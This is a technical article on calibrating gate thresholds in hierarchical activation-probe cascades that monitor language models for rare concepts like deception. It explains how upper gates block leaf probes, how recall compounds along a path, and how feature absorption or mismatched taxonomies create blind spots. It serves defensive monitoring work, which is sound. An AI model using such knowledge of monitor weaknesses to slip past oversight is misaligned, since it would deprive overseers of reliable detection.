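# Setting gate thresholds in concept-probe cascades to bound missed rare concepts

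## What a concept-probe cascade is and what counts as a miss

A concept-probe cascade monitors a large language model with a hierarchy of small classifiers, each of which detects one concept in the model's internal computations. The hierarchy runs from broad concepts down to narrow ones. The system runs the broad classifiers on everything the model processes, and runs a narrow one only where the broad ones above it have fired. This saves a lot of computation, because most text has nothing to do with most concepts. But when a broad classifier fails to fire on a passage it should have caught, nothing beneath it runs, and the system misses a narrow concept such as deception however good that concept's own classifier is. How often this happens depends largely on the threshold set for each broad classifier.

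### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token goes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called activations. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. In *GateWatch* (2026), Spanioli and David point out that a single number in such a list rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. The pattern across the whole list is more informative. A probe is a small classifier that uses this pattern to score how likely a concept is to be present. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

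The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They ran the ambition probe on layer 13 of Llama-3-8B after every new word of a story, and treated a score above 0.5 as showing ambition. The score rose above 0.5 where the newest words implied ambition and fell again once the story moved on.

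That 0.5 is a threshold, usually written τ. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, write the rule in one line:

fires if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

X is the activations, f(X) + b is the probe's raw output, and σ maps that output to the range from 0 to 1. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses, and 0.5 is not inherently the right value. A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that the concept is present. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they measured uncertainty by distance from the median score instead of from 0.5.

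### One token on its way down the hierarchy

HatCat, an open-source project created by Possum Hodgkin, has published a large concept hierarchy that serves as an example. Its concept pack *sumo-wordnet-v4* contains 7,269 concepts on five levels, with 5, 56, 1,037, 2,069 and 4,102 concepts respectively. HatCat calls its probes "lenses" and its levels "layers", but "level" avoids confusion with the layers of a transformer. Most of the concepts come from SUMO, a formal catalogue of general concepts, with links to WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The five at the top are MindsAndAgents, CreatedThings, PhysicalWorld, LivingThings and Information. HatCat itself added nine concepts for AI safety, including FalsePersonaState, for personas that mask true beliefs.

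Suppose someone trains a probe for every concept in a pack of this shape, with deception on the bottom level, and runs the whole as a strict cascade. For one token:

1. The model computes the token's activations, as it would without any monitoring.
2. The system runs the five top probes. MindsAndAgents scores 0.71 against a threshold of 0.50 and fires. The other four do not, so everything under them stays off for this token.
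3. The system runs the probes directly under MindsAndAgents (about 11 of the 56, if the concepts divide evenly), then the probes under whichever of these fire, and so on down.
4. If the probes above it on all four levels have fired, the deception probe runs, and the system flags the token if the score exceeds that probe's own threshold.

With one probe firing on each level, the system runs roughly 39 probes instead of 7,269. Had MindsAndAgents scored 0.49, only five would have run, and the system would have no deception score for that token. The four upper probes on this route are called gates because each one's score determines whether the finer probes beneath it run. The deception probe is the leaf probe, and the gates and leaf probe together make up the path.

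Systems that sort documents into large taxonomies have long worked in much the same way. *Embedding Feature Selection for Large-scale Hierarchical Classification* (2017) gives the usual reason, which is that once a document has gone to "Sci", the system only needs to consider the children of "Sci". In that version, the system picks the best-scoring child at each step, so exactly one branch survives. *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016) describes a version closer to a probe cascade, in which each node has its own classifier and passes down only the inputs that classifier accepts, so several branches can open at once, or none. A false negative at a higher classifier ends the descent, which the field calls the "blocking problem" (*A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization*, 2012).

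It is unclear whether HatCat runs as a strict cascade. The card for *sumo-wordnet-v4* mentions "hierarchical lens loading", which suggests gating. The memory figures also suggest it. HatCat's *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1*, a pack of 7,947 probes for Google's Gemma 3 4B model, takes up about 5.1 GB, while HatCat's website advertises a footprint under 1 GB of GPU memory. If both figures refer to the same probes at the same precision, no more than about a fifth of the probes can be in memory at once. But according to the same website, "every lens watches activations", which would mean no gating at all. HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web* says only that lenses are "arranged efficiently".

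The Gemma pack uses a different concept pack, called first-light, with levels numbered 0 to 6, so its count does not match the 7,269 above. Each probe is a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. HatCat trained each one on 50 positive and 50 negative examples and tested it on 20 of each. These figures, and the advertised latency of under 25 milliseconds, are the project's own claims, taken from its website and mirrored copies of its model cards. In these sources, HatCat does not publish a gate recall, a threshold or any bound on misses, for deception or anything else. The cards do not report test accuracy either, and 20 positive test examples would be too few to establish a low miss rate anyway. The pack may work well, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

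### Recall, and the measures that hide it

Gate recall is the share of a concept's true occurrences that a gate lets through, out of those that reach it. If 100 occurrences of deception reach the MindsAndAgents gate and 96 get through, the gate's recall for deception is 96% and its miss rate is 4%. A gate has a different recall for each concept beneath it. Path recall is the share of a concept's true occurrences that pass every gate and are then flagged by the leaf probe. The path's miss rate is one minus its recall.

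Prevalence is the share of traffic in which a concept is present. The pass rate is the share of all traffic that a gate lets through, and it determines how much compute is used below the gate. For a rare concept, the pass rate carries almost no information about misses. If deception occurs in one response in 10,000, a gate that catches all of it and an otherwise identical gate that catches none have pass rates that differ by only 0.01 percentage points.

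Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, has the same weakness in a cruder form. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a probe that never fires is 99.99% accurate. Most researchers know this and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But AUROC can also hide a missing concept if it is computed on labels for the gate's own broad concept.

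In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 of a million responses contain the broad concept, and 100 of those also contain the rare concept that matters. Gates A and B behave identically on the other 999,900 responses. They fire on 95% of those with the broad concept and 5% of those without it, with an AUROC of 0.990. Gate A treats the 100 responses with the rare concept like the others that contain the broad concept. Gate B scores all 100 below every response without the broad concept.

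| Measure | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the broad concept | 95.00% | 94.99% |
| AUROC on the broad concept | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Recall for the broad concept | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Pass rate | 14.00% | 13.99% |
| Recall for the rare concept | 95% | 0% |

The first four rows give little basis for choosing between these gates. AUROC is an average over positives, and the rare concept accounts for one positive in a thousand, so even the worst possible ranking of it lowers AUROC by only about 0.001.

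Computing AUROC on the rare concept itself would expose the problem with gate B, but it would not show where to put the threshold, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and a deployed probe has one. In a real case, McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output might lead to significant harm. The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development sets. On the test sets, at a threshold that let through 1% of negatives, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. (The AUROC and the 43% come from different data, so some of the gap may be a drop between datasets.) The best language-model classifier they compared it with caught 55%. At false positive rates of 20–40% the probe caught far more, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to further analysis.

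Their test sets were also half positive and half negative, unlike real traffic. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a probe with the same 43% recall and 1% false positive rate would find 43 cases per million responses, miss 57, and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That is far too many false alarms for a system that interrupts users, but a gate only passes them to the next stage, which takes a modest amount of extra computation, so the 57 misses are the problem for a gate.

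### Discarding traffic and escalating it

In this literature, "cascade" can also mean a system that uses a probe's scores to decide which cases to send to a language model. Kramár and colleagues pair a probe with a prompted language model and set two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Scores in between are uncertain, so the system sends those prompts to the language model. Deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. McKenzie and colleagues send the k% of cases nearest the median probe score to a larger model and average the two models' scores.

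This kind of escalation checks uncertain cases a second time. A gate in a concept-probe cascade has only one threshold, so it treats a case just below the threshold the same as one far below it. Kramár and colleagues' probe and language model also both test whether a prompt seeks help with a cyberattack, whereas a gate tests for a broader concept than the leaf probe does. A low score for "minds and agents" is therefore only indirect evidence against deception.

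A system that escalates can still miss attacks, because an attack that scores below the lower of the two thresholds never reaches the language model. Bounding the misses therefore requires setting that lower threshold as carefully as a gate's. Kramár and colleagues instead chose their decision thresholds to minimise a weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. That is sensible for a consumer product, but it sets no limit on the miss rate.

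### What to settle before choosing a threshold

The operator first lists the protected concepts, which are the fine-grained concepts for which they require a bound on the miss rate. The list should be short, since few people need a guarantee for concepts such as household furniture. HatCat's nine safety additions, along with deception and manipulation, would be a natural start. A miss is a true occurrence of a protected concept that the cascade failed to flag, so each concept needs a definition precise enough for labellers to agree on which occurrences are true. Abdelwahab and colleagues used a language model as labeller and refined its prompt until it exceeded 90% accuracy on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They then kept only pairs with opposite labels, which probably removed some of the errors. Even so, a labeller that is wrong several percent of the time cannot support a claim about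 a 1% miss rate. McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous and low-confidence cases from their evaluation sets, so their recall figures describe fairly clear-cut examples, whereas real traffic also includes ambiguous ones.

Next comes the unit on which to count a miss, which may be the token, the response or the conversation. This sounds like bookkeeping but it can change the answer completely. In the ambition experiment the labels belong to whole sentences while the scores arrive word by word, and the opening words of an ambitious sentence may contain nothing ambitious yet. A count per token would record those words as misses. Spanioli and David turn token-level firings into a verdict on a whole text in three ways: the feature fires on the last token, on any token, or at least twice. One firing in the middle of a response is a detection under the "any token" rule and a miss under the other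 two. (The gates in their title are logic gates and have nothing to do with cascades.)

The best way to pool token scores depends on the concept. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging diluted the signal when a long prompt contained a small piece of harmful content, and that taking the highest-scoring tokens worked better. For high-stakes interactions, McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that averaged over all the tokens did better, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on most of its content.

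Per-token recall can't be converted to per-response recall by treating tokens as independent. If a gate fires on 30% of relevant tokens and a response contains ten of them, independence would give a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that the gate fires at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a gate that misses a phrasing once will tend to miss it throughout the response. For the same reason, ten tokens from one response provide less evidence about recall than ten tokens from separate responses. A per-token cascade can also miss a concept even when each probe on the path would fire somewhere in the response. For example, a gate may fire on token 40 but close before token 57, the only token on which the leaf probe would fire. The operator has to decide whether a single token must clear the whole path or a gate stays open for the rest of the response once it fires, and then measure path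 recall on whole units under that rule.

For most protected concepts, counting misses by response is probably the right default, because a response is what an operator can block or review. Counting by conversation is more lenient, because one late detection makes up for all earlier misses, even though the harm may already be done. Counting by token makes sense mainly where the system intervenes mid-sentence.

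Last come two numbers. α is the highest miss rate the operator will accept for a protected concept over the whole path. δ is the accepted chance that the sample used to set the thresholds misleads, and that the true miss rate exceeds α anyway. The sample consists of calibration positives, which are labelled occurrences of the concept kept out of training and used only for this purpose. In symbols, the procedure for setting thresholds has to satisfy

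P(true miss rate > α) ≤ δ

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration sample. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, an operator who repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples would end up with a path that misses more than one occurrence in twenty in at most a tenth of the attempts. α depends on how much harm a miss does and δ on how much risk of a false assurance the operator can bear, so neither is a question about the probes. Both need fixing before anyone looks at the scores. An operator who picks α after seeing what the calibration positives allow can always report success.

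## How recall falls along a path of gates

The limit α applies to a whole path, but each threshold belongs to a single probe, so an operator needs to know how the misses of separate probes combine. The example path in this section passes through gates for the physical world, substances and poisons, in that order, and ends at a leaf probe for nerve agents. The four probes have invented recalls of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. All four are recalls for nerve agents, not for the gates' own broader concepts.

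### Multiplying recalls

Suppose 10,000 true occurrences of nerve agents enter the cascade. The physical-world gate passes 98% of them, the substances gate passes 97% of those, and so on.

| Probe | Occurrences that reach it | Recall on those | Rejected here | Share of all occurrences lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 10,000 | 0.98 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| Substances | 9,800 | 0.97 | 294 | 2.9 points |
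| Poisons | 9,506 | 0.95 | 475 | 4.8 points |
| Nerve agents (leaf) | 9,031 | 0.95 | 452 | 4.5 points |

The cascade flags the remaining 8,579 occurrences, so path recall is 85.8%. Together the probes miss about one occurrence in seven, even though each probe misses at most one in twenty.

To put this in symbols, let Aᵢ be the event that probe i fires on an occurrence. The chain rule of probability gives

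path recall = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃)

where every probability is over true occurrences of the concept. The four factors are the recalls in the table. The formula is exact for any set of probes because the intermediate counts cancel: 9,800/10,000 × 9,506/9,800 and so on comes to 8,579/10,000. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give the same product for their face detector, and specify that each stage's detection rate is its rate "on the examples that get through to it".

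That condition is easy to overlook in practice, because an operator often has each probe's standalone recall, measured by running the probe on every labelled occurrence with no gates above it. Multiplying standalone recalls gives the correct path recall if the probes' misses are independent given the concept, so that knowing the substances gate missed an occurrence gives no information about whether the poisons gate would miss it too. Otherwise the product is correct only by coincidence. If two probes each miss 50 of the same 1,000 occurrences, the product is 90.25%, but path recall is 95% when they miss the same 50 and 90% when none of their misses overlap.

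The probes on a path are unlikely to make independent errors, because they all read the activations of one model on one text, and a passage with odd phrasing will tend to be hard for several of them at once. Viola and Jones saw something similar with three versions of their face detector, which they had trained with different starting examples of non-faces and slightly different settings. When they kept only the detections on which at least two versions agreed, the detection rate at 50 false detections rose from 91.4% to just 92.1%, and they attributed the small gain to correlated errors.

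When misses overlap in this way, the early gates remove many of the occurrences that the later probes would also have missed. The later probes then have higher recall on the occurrences that reach them than their standalone recall, so the product of standalone recalls understates path recall.

### Bounds that hold for any overlap

A path misses an occurrence if at least one of its probes misses it. The number of missed occurrences therefore can't exceed the sum of the probes' separate misses, and it can't be smaller than the number missed by the worst probe. For standalone recalls r₁ to rₖ:

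1 − [(1 − r₁) + … + (1 − rₖ)] ≤ path recall ≤ the smallest rᵢ

If the four recalls in the example are standalone recalls, the miss rates add up to 15% and the weakest probe has a recall of 95%, so path recall lies between 85% and 95%. Out of 10,000 occurrences, the path loses 1,500 if no two probes miss the same one, 1,421 if the misses are independent, and 500 if the weakest probe misses every occurrence that any other probe misses.

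When the miss rates are small, as they are here, the recall calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case. The product and the lower bound differ only by terms that multiply two or more miss rates, such as 0.05 × 0.05. An operator who has only standalone recalls can therefore use the lower bound, which is less than a percentage point below the product in this example, without knowing how the misses overlap. The difference is much larger with weak probes. Four probes with recalls of 0.80 have a product of 41% and a lower bound of 20%.

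It's better still to measure the overlap by running every probe on the path, without gating, on every labelled occurrence and recording the scores. This takes almost no compute for a few hundred occurrences and four probes. The fraction of occurrences on which all four probes fire is the path recall in that sample. The operator can use the same scores to calculate both path recall and each gate's recall on the occurrences that reach it, at any thresholds.

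The labelled occurrences must not, however, come from the cascade's detections. Everything the cascade has flagged has already passed the physical-world gate, so that gate's measured recall on such a sample would be 100% regardless of its true recall.

### Where the losses fall

The cascade runs no further probes down a path after a rejection, so each missed occurrence is rejected by exactly one probe. The losses of 2.0, 2.9, 4.8 and 4.5 points therefore add up to 14.2 without double counting. The poisons gate and the leaf probe both miss 5% of the occurrences that reach them, but the leaf probe accounts for slightly fewer points because fewer occurrences reach it.

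These figures show where occurrences stop, not how much recall an operator would gain by fixing a probe. If a perfect gate replaced the poisons gate, the occurrences that gate used to lose (4.8 points) would reach the leaf probe, which would miss some of them. Path recall would rise by 4.5 points if the leaf probe caught 95% of them, but by only 2.4 points if they were unusual occurrences and it caught half.

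The gates also cap path recall, whatever the leaf probe's threshold. In the example they let through 90.3% of occurrences, so path recall would be 90.3% even if the leaf probe flagged everything it received. Viola and Jones found the same limit when they plotted their detector's performance at different thresholds. Lowering the final stage's threshold raised the detection rate only as far as the rate of the cascade without that stage, and they had to remove stages to raise it further. The leaf probe accounts for less than a third of the misses in this example, although operators will naturally want to adjust it because it raises the alarms.

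### Stage targets in face detection

Viola and Jones's detector has 38 stages, many more than a path through HatCat's five levels. It examines small windows of an image at many positions and sizes, and a window has to pass every stage to count as a face. Their main test set has 130 images containing 507 faces. Scanning these images at the finest step produces about 75 million windows, nearly all without a face. Most windows fail in the first two stages, so the detector computes an average of 8 of its 6,060 features per window.

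Viola and Jones set each stage's targets by working back from the overall result they want. Ten stages that each detect 99% of the faces reaching them will detect about 90% overall. Each stage can let through 30% of non-faces, because ten stages in a row reduce that to about six in a million. With 38 stages, 99% per stage would detect only 68% of faces, so keeping 90% would take about 99.7% per stage.

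Their training method minimises the total number of errors, and its default threshold rejects too many faces for this purpose, so they lower it. The first stage uses only two features. By lowering its threshold they got it to detect every face in a validation set (labelled examples kept for tuning), while it let through half of the non-faces. The rest of the procedure goes one stage at a time:

1. The user picks d, the lowest acceptable detection rate per stage, and f, the highest acceptable false positive rate per stage.
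2. The procedure trains a new stage and runs the whole cascade so far, including that stage, on the validation set.
3. It lowers the new stage's threshold until the cascade's detection rate is at least d times its rate before the new stage.
4. If the false positive rate is still more than f times its previous value, the procedure adds features to the stage and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The third step applies the chain rule. The procedure measures the running cascade, so it evaluates each stage on the faces that reach it, and the overlap between misses needs no separate treatment. The same approach suits a path of concept gates. The operator sets thresholds from the top down and tests each gate on the occurrences that earlier gates let through.

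The recall targets may be harder to transfer, because all 38 stages detect the same thing and train on the same faces, whereas a physical-world gate trains on a concept far broader than nerve agents. Such a gate may not reach 99.7% recall for nerve agents at any useful pass rate. The procedure also doesn't account for chance in which validation faces were chosen, so meeting its targets doesn't bound recall at a stated confidence level.

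Later stages also receive harder examples. Viola and Jones note that the non-faces that survive the first stage are harder than typical ones, so a deeper stage has a higher false positive rate at the same detection rate. Similarly, the substances gate has already removed most of the text that is easy to tell apart from poisons, so keeping the poisons gate's recall at 95% will probably mean letting through a larger share of what reaches it.

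On the test set, the detector found 76.1% of the faces with 10 false detections, 91.4% with 50 and 94.1% with 422. Even at the most lenient of these settings, it missed about one face in seventeen.

### Blocking in text classification

Researchers on document classification call losses at the upper levels "blocking" and have long complained about them. Lim, Sun and Ng (2003), in *Performance measurement framework for hierarchical text classification*, describe a weak classifier high in the hierarchy as a bottleneck for every classifier under it. They propose a measure of blocking for individual classifiers, so that a developer who sees poor results at the bottom can find the bottleneck.

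In *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification* (2004), Lim, Sun and colleagues tested three remedies for blocking on the Reuters news collection, using support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier. Threshold reduction lowers the upper classifiers' thresholds so that more documents pass. The extended multiplicative method combines the scores of classifiers at different levels, so a high score lower down can make up for a low one above. Restricted voting changes the hierarchy so that a document rejected at one point can reach the lower classifiers by another path. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy, and restricted voting did best.

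Shen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Three-way decisions based blocking reduction models in hierarchical classification*, tested later versions of these ideas on photographs of 46 kinds of clothing, grouped under three headings (upper-body, lower-body and full-body). An ordinary top-down classifier got 60.04% right, compared with 61.02% for a classifier that ignored the hierarchy. A multiplicative method recovered only 1.45% of the images that the top classifier had sent down the wrong branch.

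Shen and colleagues argue that remedies like these, which adjust scores but not the hierarchy, do little to reduce blocking. They include threshold reduction in this group but did not test it, and the 2004 experiments found that lowering thresholds helped.

Their pessimism about thresholds probably doesn't apply to probes. In the clothing system, the top classifier picks one of three branches, so the correct branch has to score higher than the other two. A concept gate compares its score only with its own threshold. Lowering that threshold uses more compute but can only let more occurrences through, and at a threshold of zero the gate would block nothing. Multiplicative methods are a poor fit for probes because they need the lower probe's score, so the system has to run that probe on the traffic the gate was supposed to discard.

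### Concepts with several parents

Silla and Freitas (2010) describe class hierarchies as typically either trees or directed acyclic graphs. In a directed acyclic graph, a category can have several parents but cannot be its own ancestor. Lim, Sun and Ng thought this was perhaps the most common structure in web directories such as Yahoo!. Nerve agents fit equally well under poisons and weapons. If the hierarchy includes both links, the system runs the leaf probe when either parent fires, so the weapons route can catch an occurrence that the poisons route missed.

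The total recall is then

recall by the first route + (share of occurrences that only the second route brings to the leaf probe × the leaf probe's recall on those)

The first term is 85.8%, and the gates on the first route stop 9.7% of occurrences. Suppose the weapons route starts from a different top-level gate and lets 85% of occurrences through to the leaf probe. If the two routes' misses are independent, the second route recovers 85% of the 9.7%, or 8.2 points. A leaf probe that catches 95% of those brings total recall to 93.6%. If the weapons route also stops everything that the poisons route stops, it adds nothing. If it stops none of those occurrences, total recall reaches 95%, assuming that the leaf probe does as well on the recovered occurrences as on the others. It may well do worse, since other probes have already missed them.

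Gates shared by both routes further limit how much recall the second route can restore. If weapons also sit under the physical world, both routes lose the same 2.0 points at the physical-world gate, and total recall can't exceed 93.1% with the same leaf probe. A second parent is therefore most useful when the routes separate at the top.

An operator can also add parents deliberately, roughly as Shen and colleagues did in one of their own methods. They used validation images to find which kinds of clothing were sent down which wrong branch, then added a link from that branch to that kind of clothing. This recovered 12.32% of the blocked images. An older method they tested, which links a branch to every category in another branch that it is often confused with, recovered 3.87%. On a smaller set of 15 dog breeds, the older method did better, by 8.70% to 6.52%. Both methods left most of the blocked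 images unrecovered, and it isn't clear which is the better way to choose links.

The older method raised overall accuracy on the clothing images from 60.04% to 60.72%, but it lowered macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, from 32.38% to 31.60%. Some categories therefore got worse, probably because each lower classifier now had more categories to choose between. Separate probes don't choose between categories, so with thresholds unchanged, an extra parent can't lower any concept's recall. It does send more traffic to the leaf probe, which uses more compute and produces more false alarms.

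### Gates across tokens

So far each occurrence has passed or failed each gate once. When the unit is a whole response, the probes on a path may fire on different tokens, and the operator needs a rule for combining those firings. There are at least three possible rules:

- **Same token:** the cascade flags the response only if a single token clears every probe on the path.
- **Stay open:** once a gate has fired, it remains open for the rest of the response.
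- **Look back:** when a gate fires, the system runs the probes beneath it on the whole response, including earlier tokens whose activations it has stored.

The choice can matter more than any of the thresholds. Suppose a response has ten relevant tokens, each of the four probes fires on 30% of relevant tokens, and all firings are independent.

| Rule | Chance of flagging the response |
|---|---|
| Same token | 8% |
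| Stay open | 58% |
| Look back | 89% |

Under the same-token rule, each of the ten tokens has a 0.3⁴ = 0.81% chance of clearing all four probes. Under the look-back rule, each probe only has to fire on one of the ten tokens, which has a 97.2% chance, so the chance that all four fire is 0.972⁴, or about 89%. The stay-open rule comes in between because order matters. If the leaf probe would fire only on the third relevant token and the poisons gate first opens on the sixth, the cascade misses the response. The stay-open rule's 58% is the chance of at least four successes in 13 tries at 30% each, because each token without a flag ends in one failure and the cascade needs four successes before its tenth failure. Real firings are not independent. Probes on the same path probably tend to fire on the same tokens, which would narrow the gap between the rules, but an operator can't assume it disappears.

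The choice of rule also affects the lower bound. Suppose an operator records whether each probe fires on any token in a response, and gets recalls of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. Under the look-back rule, the cascade flags a response exactly when all four probes fire somewhere in it, so the lower bound of 85% holds. It doesn't hold under the same-token rule, because the four probes might never fire on the same token, and path recall would then be zero. The bound can also fail under the stay-open rule if the probes fire in the wrong order. The upper bound of 95% holds under all three rules.

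The chain rule still works if each step includes the steps before it. Under the same-token rule, a response passes the poisons gate if at least one token clears all three of the physical-world, substances and poisons gates. The operator counts the responses that pass each step and divides each count by the one before it to get that gate's recall.

Viola and Jones's detector uses the equivalent of the same-token rule, since one window has to pass all 38 stages, but it has two advantages over a concept path. Every stage tests for a face, so a window that passes one stage is likely to pass the next. A face also appears in many overlapping windows of slightly different position or size, and the detector usually fires on several of them. By contrast, a response that mentions a nerve agent once, in passing, may have only one or two tokens on which the leaf probe could fire.

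More lenient rules use more compute. If a gate fires wrongly on 1% of tokens, independently for each token, it will fire wrongly at least once in 99% of 500-token responses. Under the stay-open rule, it then stays open for most of the response. Under the look-back rule, the system runs the probes beneath it on every token. Either way, the gate saves little compute on long responses. Memory is a smaller problem. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for 1,000 tokens take about 8 MB.

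A reasonable compromise is to let each firing open the gate only for nearby tokens, such as the 50 on either side. This catches firings that are close together in either order, and a stray firing early in a long response doesn't keep the gate open to the end. The lower bound from separately measured recalls doesn't hold under this rule either, so the operator has to measure path recall by running the complete rule on labelled responses.

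## Why a coarse gate misses particular fine concepts

The nerve-agent example used each gate's recall for nerve agents. Developers more often measure a gate's recall over all positives of its own broad concept, such as everything that mentions a poison. The comparison of gates A and B showed that this average can be high even when the gate misses a particular fine concept.

### What average recall guarantees

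Suppose a test set contains 10,000 passages about poisons, and 50 of them (0.5%) are about nerve agents. A gate with 99% recall misses 100 passages, and those 100 could include all 50 about nerve agents. In general, if a gate's average recall is R and a fine concept accounts for a share s of the gate's positives, the gate's recall for that concept is at least

1 − (1 − R) / s

When s is no larger than 1 − R, the average guarantees nothing.

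| Concept's share of the gate's positives | Lowest possible recall if the average is 99% | Average needed to guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 80% | 99.75% |
| 1% | 0% | 99.95% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 99.975% |

Measuring recall on nerve agents directly takes far fewer labelled positives than confirming an average recall of 99.975%, which would take tens of thousands.

These are worst cases. If a gate missed passages at random, its recall for nerve agents would also be about 99%, but there are several reasons to expect misses to be concentrated in particular concepts.

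### Rare concepts missing from the training data

Suppose a developer trains a gate on 50 positive examples and tests it on 20, as HatCat did, and draws them in proportion to how often they occur. A concept that makes up 0.5% of the gate's positives then has a 22% chance of appearing in the training examples and a 10% chance of appearing in the test examples. Most gates trained this way would have no training examples of the concept, and most tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

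Spreading the examples evenly over the concepts beneath a gate helps low in the hierarchy but not at the top, where a single gate can block the most concepts. In a hierarchy shaped like *sumo-wordnet-v4*, each of the five top gates has about 1,450 concepts beneath it, so 50 examples can cover at most about 3% of them. A gate on the third level has only about six, so 50 examples would give each about eight.

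A rare concept can also end up among the gate's negative training examples. If the taxonomy lists nerve agents only under weapons, a developer who takes the poisons gate's negatives from other branches may train the gate not to fire on nerve agents.

A gate may still fire on concepts absent from its training data if the model represents them much like concepts in that data. The evidence on geometry below bears on how likely this is.

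### Feature absorption

A developer who has no labelled examples can take gates from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each direction, called a feature, represents by looking at the text that activates it. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once.

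That penalty can make a general feature fail to fire on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with artificial data containing four known features, one of which (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), as "elephant" occurs only with "animal". The SAE learned a general feature that fired when the parent was present without the child, but not when both were present. The SAE's feature for the child had absorbed the parent's direction, so they call the effect absorption. They had seen the same pattern in real SAEs, in features for the first letter of a word.

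A short calculation shows why training favours this. Let p be the parent's direction and c the part that the child adds, at right angles to p, so that an elephant produces the activations p + c. Suppose the child's feature absorbs a fraction δ of the parent:

- The parent's feature has strength 1 − δ and contributes (1 − δ)p.
- The child's feature has strength 1 and contributes c + δp.

The contributions add up to p + c for any δ, so accuracy stays the same, while the total strength falls from 2 to 2 − δ. A penalty on total strength therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the "animal" feature doesn't fire on any elephant. It still fires on other animals, so its average recall may look fine. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the right words and misses an arbitrary 5%.

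Later work has found a milder form of absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of SAE on image data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* One of their measures is how often a parent feature fires when its child does, counting any activation above zero as firing. This is close to gate recall, with the child's firing in place of a human label. They found that even when both features fire, a strong child tends to go with a weak parent. A gate with a higher threshold would turn some of these weak activations into misses on the clearest examples of the child concept. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a nested series of dictionaries so that general features have to work on their own, reduced complete absorption but not this milder form.

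Their results may also understate the problem for rare concepts. They linked two features as parent and child only if the parent was active on about 90% of the child's firings, weighted by strength. This rule excludes the worst cases of absorption. They also dropped features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because rates calculated from so few cases are unreliable.

*C²R* (2026) traces absorption to training that measures sparsity one example at a time, and reports that encouraging consistency across examples reduces it significantly. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different loss, in which a shared family feature crowds out the separate child features. Suppose k children are active, each adds a part of size α to the shared direction, and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. Keeping only the shared feature increases the error by kα² and reduces the penalty by (k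 − 1)λ, so it gives a lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In a cascade, this would remove leaf features and leave the gates in place.

None of this applies directly to a probe trained on labels, because its training does not reward splitting work between parent and child. Absorption researchers use such probes as their reference. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a linear probe to find the true direction of a child concept and compares SAE features with it. Absorption is therefore a strong reason to avoid SAE features as gates for protected concepts, but a labelled probe can similarly miss a concept that its training data leaves out.

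### Taxonomies that don't match the model

People wrote the catalogues behind HatCat's hierarchy, and a model may group things differently. Grandien and colleagues studied the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They found a feature for birds that also covered angels, probably because both have wings and feathers. Another feature, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. They attribute this second grouping to CLIP's training, which leads it to place things that share a word close together.

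Language models make comparable mistakes. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to place named things in a hierarchy in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Their method correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans at one level, but as fish rather than mammals at the next. In a strict cascade, a mammals gate with the same weakness would prevent the cetacean probe from running, although that probe would have been right.

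A coarse gate seems especially likely to miss safety concepts, since many of them don't have an obvious parent. HatCat's FalsePersonaState could reasonably go under minds and agents or under information, and the parent a person picks may not match the model's activations.

### Layers and token averaging

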